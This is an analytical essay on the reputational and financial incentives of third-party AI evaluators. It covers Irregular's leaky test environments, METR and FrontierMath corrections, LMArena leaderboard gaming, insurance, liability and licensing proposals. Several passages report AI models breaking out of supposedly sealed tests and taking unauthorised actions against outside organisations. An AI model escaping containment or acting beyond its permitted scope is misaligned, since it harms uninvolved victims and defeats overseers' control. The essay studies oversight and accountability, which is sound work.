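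Irregular was slower to give its own account. In early August it declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A week later Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which attributes the clash of names to "human oversight" and puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but gives no total. Irregular wrote in the summary that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but wrote further down that it had waited for some of them. Google's confirmation came five weeks later.

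Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents with one cause are still several incidents. He added that outsiders could not test any of the claims in Irregular's post. Irregular gave three explanations for the name clash: its staff had made a mistake, the website was obscure, and new websites keep appearing. Its plan to recheck names regularly would help mainly with new websites.

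### What Irregular lost

OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with Irregular. Meta's spokesperson blamed the firm but still described it as a company that Meta uses. In September, Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, told Globes that the bad publicity had caused no damage and that work with the leading developers had grown. He has an interest in saying so, but investors were by then discussing a higher valuation for the firm, which supports his claim.

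Irregular did face some consequences. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them on stricter terms by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for evaluators to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run as it happens. Irregular also cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This makes its tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

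The mistake looks more like negligence than honest error. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, and the firm usually has only two or three days to complete an evaluation. But checking whether a supposedly sealed environment can reach the internet takes little time given the harm it can prevent, and Lahav called the fix "very straightforward".

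The clients had reasons to stay with Irregular. Anthropic accepted that it could also have checked the connection and the records, so it could hardly blame Irregular alone. Developers also have few alternatives. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's ability to carry out attacks, says in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that firms like Irregular are necessary but need better safeguards.

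Perhaps most importantly, the main victims of the models' break-ins were organisations that had never hired Irregular, so they had no business to take away from it. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' own systems. The victims could still sue, but a lawsuit would depend on legal liability, not reputation.

Irregular's growth doesn't prove that it escaped punishment, because demand for testing was growing too. If a market doubles and a firm's share falls from 40% to 30%, its sales still rise by half. Nobody outside the firm knows how much faster it would have grown without the scandal.

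The UK AI Security Institute had a similar failure that summer and was more open about it. It had deliberately given models internet access, and they took unauthorised actions outside the test on 19 occasions. Its own monitoring caught the activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour. The institute published the number of incidents, the models involved and the detection times, and promised an independent review. OpenAI thanked both evaluators in the same post and said it looked forward to working with both. Its response gave no sign that the institute had earned extra trust by being more open.

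### METR's lower estimates

In March 2026 METR corrected the statistical modelling behind its chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete. The correction cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, enough to lower a 12-hour estimate to 9.6 hours. If task length doubles every four months, a 20% cut equals about 39 days of progress, so the correction changed individual scores more than the overall trend.

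METR published the correction itself. The error was more likely honest than the result of bias, although the old figures had made recent models look more capable, which tends to attract attention. METR gave up the more striking numbers voluntarily, and careful researchers can disagree about choices in statistical modelling.

METR shows no obvious sign of having suffered for it. Donors made large new commitments over the following months. In July OpenAI (2026) brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved in its own break-in, and Anthropic planned a METR review of the Irregular incidents. An evaluator that people still trust can therefore gain work when other evaluators fail.

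METR was also candid about the theft of its access key for AI models. METR (2026) explained that staff had not noticed the thief's heavy use because their own large tests often produced similar error messages. METR also wasn't paying for the usage, so it had no spending limit that would have cut the thief off and alerted staff that something was wrong.

### FrontierMath's funder and its errors

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems for testing AI models. When Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems said they hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train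 models on them.

Critics had a reason to suspect bias, but no proof that anyone had cheated. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that Epoch should have insisted on more openness. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI's own score came from a different version using more computing power, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, Epoch was evidently willing to publish a result unflattering to its funder.

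FrontierMath remained in use, and OpenAI quoted its own scores on the benchmark when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. People outside the field may be less forgiving about conflicts of interest. Leicht describes how Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, the California AI bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells AI evaluations. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced political support for the bill, even though nobody had found a faulty evaluation.

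In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath and reported that errors had affected 42% of the problems. People had relied on the test for a year and a half. An error rate that high would suggest negligence in a school exam, but few people can check research-level mathematics, so it is harder to say how many of the errors Epoch should have caught. An error in an answer key usually causes a correct answer to be marked wrong. This makes models look weaker and gives their developers a reason to complain, so such errors are more likely to come to light than ones that make models look stronger.

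Epoch's main funder was apparently not put off. Its largest grant came four months after the correction.

### Critics with interests of their own

In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. SWE-bench Pro is a programming test made by Scale AI, a company that mainly prepares training data for AI developers. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a perfect model would score about 70% on the public tasks.

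OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro five months earlier as a replacement for an older test with similar faults, so even an expert user can take time to notice such problems. OpenAI had some incentive to criticise the test, because its competitor Meta had bought 49% of Scale in 2025. But the tasks are public, so other developers can check the criticism.

Scale probably has little at stake in SWE-bench Pro. If every developer stopped using the test, Scale would lose some prestige but could keep almost all of its data business. Its total franchise value is therefore a poor measure of its incentive to keep the test accurate.

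LMArena faced a more direct accusation of unfairness. It runs a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous AI models. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

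This would inflate the scores even if every vote were honest. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that submits only one version doesn't get this advantage.

LMArena disputed some of the findings and pointed out that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, but their argument about picking the best score doesn't depend on their motives. The rules benefited large developers whose models LMArena needed to attract visitors, so this case comes closest of these to bias, whether or not anyone intended it.

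LMArena raised $100m at a reported valuation of $600m the month after the criticism, and $150m at $1.7bn in January 2026. Investors were counting on future income, which depends on visitors and paying customers. Developers that did well under the rules had little reason to leave, even if the criticism was fair.

### When admitting a mistake helps

A correction shows that the evaluator made a mistake and was willing to admit it. Whether this improves its reputation depends on whether careless evaluators also admit their mistakes.

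Suppose a donor considers 200 evaluators, half careful and half careless. In a given year, 20% of the careful ones make a serious error, and 90% of those publish a correction. Among the careless ones, 50% make a serious error, but only 20% of those publish a correction. The donor will see 18 corrections from careful evaluators and 10 from careless ones. An evaluator that publishes a correction therefore has a 64% chance of being careful, up from 50%.

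If outsiders expose a fifth of the hidden errors, an evaluator caught this way has only about a 5% chance of being careful. But if careless evaluators published 60% of their errors, perhaps because they expected someone to find them anyway, the donor would see 30 corrections from them. A correction would then lower the donor's estimate of the chance that the evaluator is careful from 50% to 38%. An admission is therefore most persuasive when the evaluator could easily have kept quiet.

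In a related study of science, *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) found that after researchers retracted a paper, citations of their earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year. They did not fall this way when the researchers had reported the error themselves. This suggests that self-correction protects a reputation, though not that it improves one.

Hiding a mistake can still be tempting. Suppose an evaluator with a franchise value of $13.5m would lose 5% of it ($675,000) by admitting an error, and 60% ($8.1m) if someone else exposed it. An evaluator that considered only its expected loss would hide the error if the chance of exposure was below about 8%. Publishing its data and methods makes exposure more likely and so gives an evaluator a stronger reason to correct its own mistakes.

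### The case that has not happened

These cases cover a short period and include only mistakes that someone chose to reveal. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that no independent institution would have discovered the break-ins if the companies had kept quiet. They are campaigning for licensed evaluators, but they are right that the public could not have known otherwise. If evaluators and developers hid their worst failures, the known cases would make evaluators look more careful than they are.

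There is also no known case in which an evaluator's false reassurance led to a catastrophe. Such a mistake might be hard to blame on anyone, because evaluators rarely say whether a developer should release a model. Leicht suggests adding a clear recommendation to each set of results, which would make it easier to tell later who was wrong.

Clients that forgave a faulty test might still abandon an evaluator after a disaster. Arthur Andersen paid a $7m penalty in June 2001 over its audits of the company Waste Management, and most of its clients stayed. They left the following year, after another client, the energy company Enron, collapsed.

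## Insurance, licences and other substitutes for a reputational bond

An AI evaluator worth $20m has little to lose compared with a $100bn disaster, and so far clients have mostly forgiven evaluators' mistakes. Several proposals would put other people's money at risk as well, or give evaluators a licence they could lose. Most would bind AI developers and affect evaluators only indirectly, by changing what developers want from an evaluation.

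| Proposal | What is at stake | How much | Who judges a failure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | A firm's own wealth | The legal minimum | Courts | Whichever firms the law covers |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer's capital | The policy limit | Courts, and the insurer when it sets the premium | Usually developers |
| Shared liability | Rival developers' wealth | What the responsible developer cannot pay | Courts | Developers |
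| Government indemnity | Fees paid in advance | The expected harm | A panel of experts | Developers |
| Near-miss damages | The developer's wealth | At most its assets | Courts | Developers |
| Licences for evaluators | The right to operate | At most the evaluator's franchise value | A regulator | Evaluators |

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

Shavell (1986) showed that firms with few assets take too little care. Shavell (2005) examined two remedies, minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance.

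The simpler rule lets a firm take part in a risky activity only if it has a minimum amount of assets. This keeps out the firms that would take the least care. In Shavell's model, it doesn't make the remaining firms more careful, and it keeps out some poorer firms whose work would be worth the risk. The best minimum is therefore always lower than the possible harm. A minimum of $400m would exclude METR, and in the earlier example an evaluator that just met it would still take far too little care.

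The other remedy lets firms make up the shortfall with liability insurance. Whether this makes them more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. Without insurance, the evaluator in the earlier example, which is worth $20m, skips the $1m of tests that would halve a 1% chance of a $100bn disaster, because they would cut its own expected loss by only $100,000.

Now suppose the law makes the evaluator buy $400m of cover, and premiums equal the average claim. An insurer that can check whether the evaluator ran the tests will charge $2m if it did and $4m if it didn't. Running the tests saves $2m in premiums, so the evaluator runs them. An insurer that can't check has to charge $4m either way. The evaluator then has only $16m left to lose, so the tests are worth $80,000 to it instead of $100,000, and insurance has made it slightly less careful.

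Shavell gives an example in which minimum assets work better for this reason. Half the people own 20 and half own 50. Spending 2.49 on care cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Uninsured people with 50 take care because it saves them 2.50 on average. A premium of just 0.3 would leave them with too little to lose for care to be worthwhile, so excluding the people with 20 does more good than any insurance requirement. Shavell also mentions banning liability insurance, since people who fear ruin may take more care.

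Compulsory insurance also excludes anyone who can't afford the premium. Even if the evaluator ran the tests, $1bn of cover would cost it $5m, which is all the cash it has. Shavell expects this problem to matter less for firms that can borrow against future profits, and a commercial evaluator could add the premium to its fees. A nonprofit that sells nothing would have to ask its donors for the money.

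### Making the insurer the evaluator's client

A law could avoid excluding small evaluators by requiring developers to buy the insurance. Weil (2026) argues for this in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. He expects developers that choose and pay their own evaluators to look for lenient ones, as issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer has a reason to estimate the risk accurately, because it pays claims if its estimate is too low and loses the client if its estimate is too high. It could employ its own specialists or hire an independent evaluator. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, neither of which would require AI expertise.

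Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which looks like the same conflict of interest. Weil thinks the arrangement works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they demand real testing. An AI model, however, might be used to attack a company that never bought anything from its developer. Shavell makes a similar distinction, and considers financial requirements undesirable when a firm's only victims are its own customers.

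Under Weil's plan, the insurer would pay the evaluator's fees, so a developer that disliked a report could no longer threaten to take them to another evaluator. The developer could still restrict the evaluator's access or offer jobs to its staff. The evaluator's own bond would be no larger, but the insurer would have a strong reason to check the evaluator's work.

Weil notes that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, in reply to sceptics who doubt that anyone can price a disaster that has never happened. Insurers can charge more when a model is hard to assess, which would reward developers for being open. Weil would also have insurers reassess a developer whenever it began a major training run or released a model for anyone to download.

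Insurers can also reduce their payouts by winning lawsuits, without making anyone safer. A post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) raises this possibility, although its author works for a company that sells AI insurance. Weil accepts that bearing risk isn't enough to make an insurer careful. He would also require the insurer to hold enough capital and to leave the developer with part of every loss.

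CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a current wave of policies that exclude AI. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

### How far $5bn of insurance reaches

Suppose a developer has $10bn and buys $5bn of insurance, and a mistake could cause $100bn of harm. As in the earlier example, spending x million dollars on care lowers the chance of the disaster to 1% ÷ (1 + x). The table shows how much care would be worth buying if everyone whose money was at stake decided together and could observe the care they were paying for.

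| Who pays for the harm | Money at stake | Care worth buying | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | $20m | nothing | 1% |
| The insurer | $5bn | $6m | 0.14% |
| The insurer and the developer | $15bn | $11m | 0.08% |
| The insurer and five such developers | $55bn | $22m | 0.04% |
| Everyone who would be harmed | $100bn | $31m | 0.03% |

The insurance would cover only 5% of the harm, but it would justify enough care to remove most of the risk, because the first few million dollars of care do the most good in this example. If the only useful precaution cost $100m and halved the risk, it would save society $500m on average but the insurer only $25m, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it.

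The limit matters more as the possible harm grows, because the insurer would still pay for only $6m of care. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16tn, and $5bn is 0.03% of that. Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor on the most extreme risks, and he wants public oversight of those risks. He adds that precautions against smaller losses, such as better containment during tests, are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes. That is true of some dangers, but an insurer, like an evaluator, has reason to concentrate on the failures it will have to pay for.

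Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds. In the scheme in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, they put cash into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose the cash if a defined disaster happens. The money is already there when victims need it, which a developer's own promise to pay can't guarantee. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers. A free backstop would compensate victims but wouldn't give anyone a reason to be careful.

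### Making developers pay for one another

In the fourth row of the table, developers share the cost of one another's disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe it caused, the others should cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky it was, based on measures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI. American states already run similar schemes for insurers, in which the surviving companies pay the claims of a bankrupt one.

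In the $100bn example, the responsible developer and its insurer would pay $15bn, and the other four developers would each lose their $10bn. Halving the 1% chance of the disaster would be worth $50m to each rival, so any one of them would gain by paying for $1m of extra tests at a competitor. The audit partners in the earlier example each had too little to gain from checking a colleague's work.

Making developers pay for their rivals' disasters could also help evaluators resist pressure, because each developer would have reason to want strict evaluators for all its rivals. Friedman expects developers to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits, and suggests a clear exemption from competition law so that they can.

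A developer might take less care if its rivals would pay for its mistakes. Friedman therefore proposes that rivals pay only after the developer has spent all its own assets. Under current law, the public bears losses beyond that point, so the developer's own incentive wouldn't get worse and its rivals would gain a reason to restrain it. But he hesitates to require bankruptcy, because the failing developer might be close to an important advance in safety. His alternatives include a fixed threshold, with rivals' payments treated as loans.

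The scheme depends on courts finding someone liable, as Friedman acknowledges. It also depends on the other developers still having money. A disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could wipe out most of the value of all five developers at once.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout proposes that the government require developers to join a public indemnity scheme and charge them a fee for each large training run, before anything goes wrong. If experts put the chance of a $100bn disaster at 1%, a fair fee would be $1bn. A developer that convinced them it had halved the risk would save $500m, which equals the reduction in society's expected loss. Because developers pay in advance, their incentive to reduce risk doesn't depend on any court or customer surviving the disaster.

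A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would supply the probabilities. Nobody can check answers about an event that hasn't happened, so Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which experts give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. For example, if experts expected 10% of the panel to say "one in a hundred" and 25% did, those who said it would be paid more. Under the method's assumptions, an expert who believes most others are honest earns the most by being honest too.

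Developers would still want to lower their fees by understating the risk. Trout would ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee, and make sure most of the experts were independent. But honest experts can all be wrong, and he accepts that the method needs more testing.

American nuclear plants paid for a similar indemnity through fees based on their power output. Trout criticises these fees because they gave operators little reason to run the plants more safely. He recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. If the fee depended on that alone, better evaluations would not lower it.

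A fair fee for the worst risks could exceed what any developer can pay. At the earlier value of $10m per life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would cost $80bn. Charging that much would amount to a ban. That may be the right answer if the estimate is sound, but the decision would depend heavily on a survey.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, set high enough to make the developer bear the risk of the catastrophe it nearly caused. Suppose a developer has $10bn, and its practices create a 20% chance of a near miss and a 1% chance of a $100bn catastrophe, for which nobody could make it pay. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1bn. Damages of $5bn after a near miss would also cost the developer $1bn on average, and it could afford to pay them.

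If the chance of a near miss were only 5%, the damages would have to be $20bn, which is more than the developer owns. In this example, the method therefore works only if near misses are at least ten times as common as the catastrophe. It couldn't work on an evaluator worth $20m, because near misses would have to be 5,000 times as common.

Trout objects that such damages may violate the constitutional right to due process. He also expects courts to estimate the risk so erratically that developers may find good lawyers a better investment than safety. But even a penalty that is wrong by half can encourage more care than no penalty. Trout's fee would give developers a clearer signal, while damages have the advantage that courts award them only after an event they can examine.

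### Licences for evaluators

A licence puts the evaluator's own business at stake, because a regulator can revoke it. Revocation can't cost the evaluator more than its franchise value, but licensing makes losing that value more likely. Suppose a scandal would cost the evaluator half of its $15m franchise value, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering poor work. Its expected loss from poor work is $1.5m. If a regulator's inspections raised that chance to 50%, and the regulator closed every evaluator it caught, the expected loss would be $7.5m.

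Several recent bills and laws would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers. According to Weil, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has begun a pilot in which it may approve up to five IVOs. A developer with an IVO's certificate would have an advantage in court, but not complete protection.

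If only five evaluators were licensed, each could probably charge more and would therefore lose more if it lost its licence. But a regulator might hesitate to close one, because developers would have only four others to rely on, much as some large companies have no real alternative to the Big Four audit firms.

California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, although Weil's essay, published in late July, says that the bill failed. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text and the legislature's record of official actions, which shows that the Senate accepted the last amendments by 37 votes to none on 30 August and Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 9 September. It is now Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 laws.

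Weil was describing an earlier version of the bill, which included a liability shield. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill first made certification a defence against lawsuits, then weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Later amendments removed both. Under the law as passed, an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

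The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. The state can suspend or end an IVO's status for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or weak cybersecurity. Developers may pay IVOs, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out the simplest kind of bribe, though a developer can still choose a more lenient IVO next time.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers all auditors who check AI companies' compliance with California law. Starting in 2029, it bars unregistered auditors from doing this work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. Old records make it easier to trace a failure to a careless audit. Newsom has since brought the main deadlines forward to 2027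 and asked for advice on stationing IVOs inside the leading developers, due by 16 November 2026.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills because it feared conflicting state and national standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the state to follow existing professional standards where practicable.

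Weil's more basic objection to licensing is that a regulator would need expertise to spot a lenient evaluator, and governments use private evaluators because they lack that expertise. But checking whether an evaluator ran the tests it listed, or had a financial interest in the result, takes less expertise than deciding whether a model is safe. Licensing should therefore help more with cheating than with tests that nobody yet knows to be inadequate.

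The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 includes an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it creates no licence that the companies or their auditors could lose.

### Relying less on any bond

Other measures would reduce the temptation to cheat, or make cheating easier to detect, so that a small bond could go further.

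Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use the money to assign an evaluator to each model. A developer could then no longer reward a mild report with more work. If the rules also guaranteed access to the model, this would remove the pressure DeAngelo described, in which a client threatens to leave. The body running the fund might come under developers' influence, and evaluators with a steady supply of work might become complacent. The body could limit complacency by giving more work to evaluators whose results held up when others repeated their tests.

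Repeating evaluations also raises the chance of detection, d. Suppose a second team repeats a quarter of all evaluations, chosen at random after the first team has finished, and recognises careless work 80% of the time. Then d is at least 20%. If a scandal would destroy most of METR's estimated franchise value of $13.5m, the threat of losing it would be more than enough to deter skimping that saved $1m.

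The repeats would add roughly a quarter to the cost of evaluation. They would also miss any danger that both teams' methods overlooked. Using a team with different methods, and paying it extra for new findings, would make such misses less likely but disagreements harder to interpret.

Readers of an evaluation also need to know how thorough it was. In January 2026, researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of developers, ranging from an audit of limited duration (AAL-1) to continuous checks designed to withstand deception (AAL-4). Developers would presumably prefer the cheapest level that buyers would accept. But an insurer or regulator could demand a higher level for more capable models, and could then compare the evaluator's records with the specific checks that level requires.
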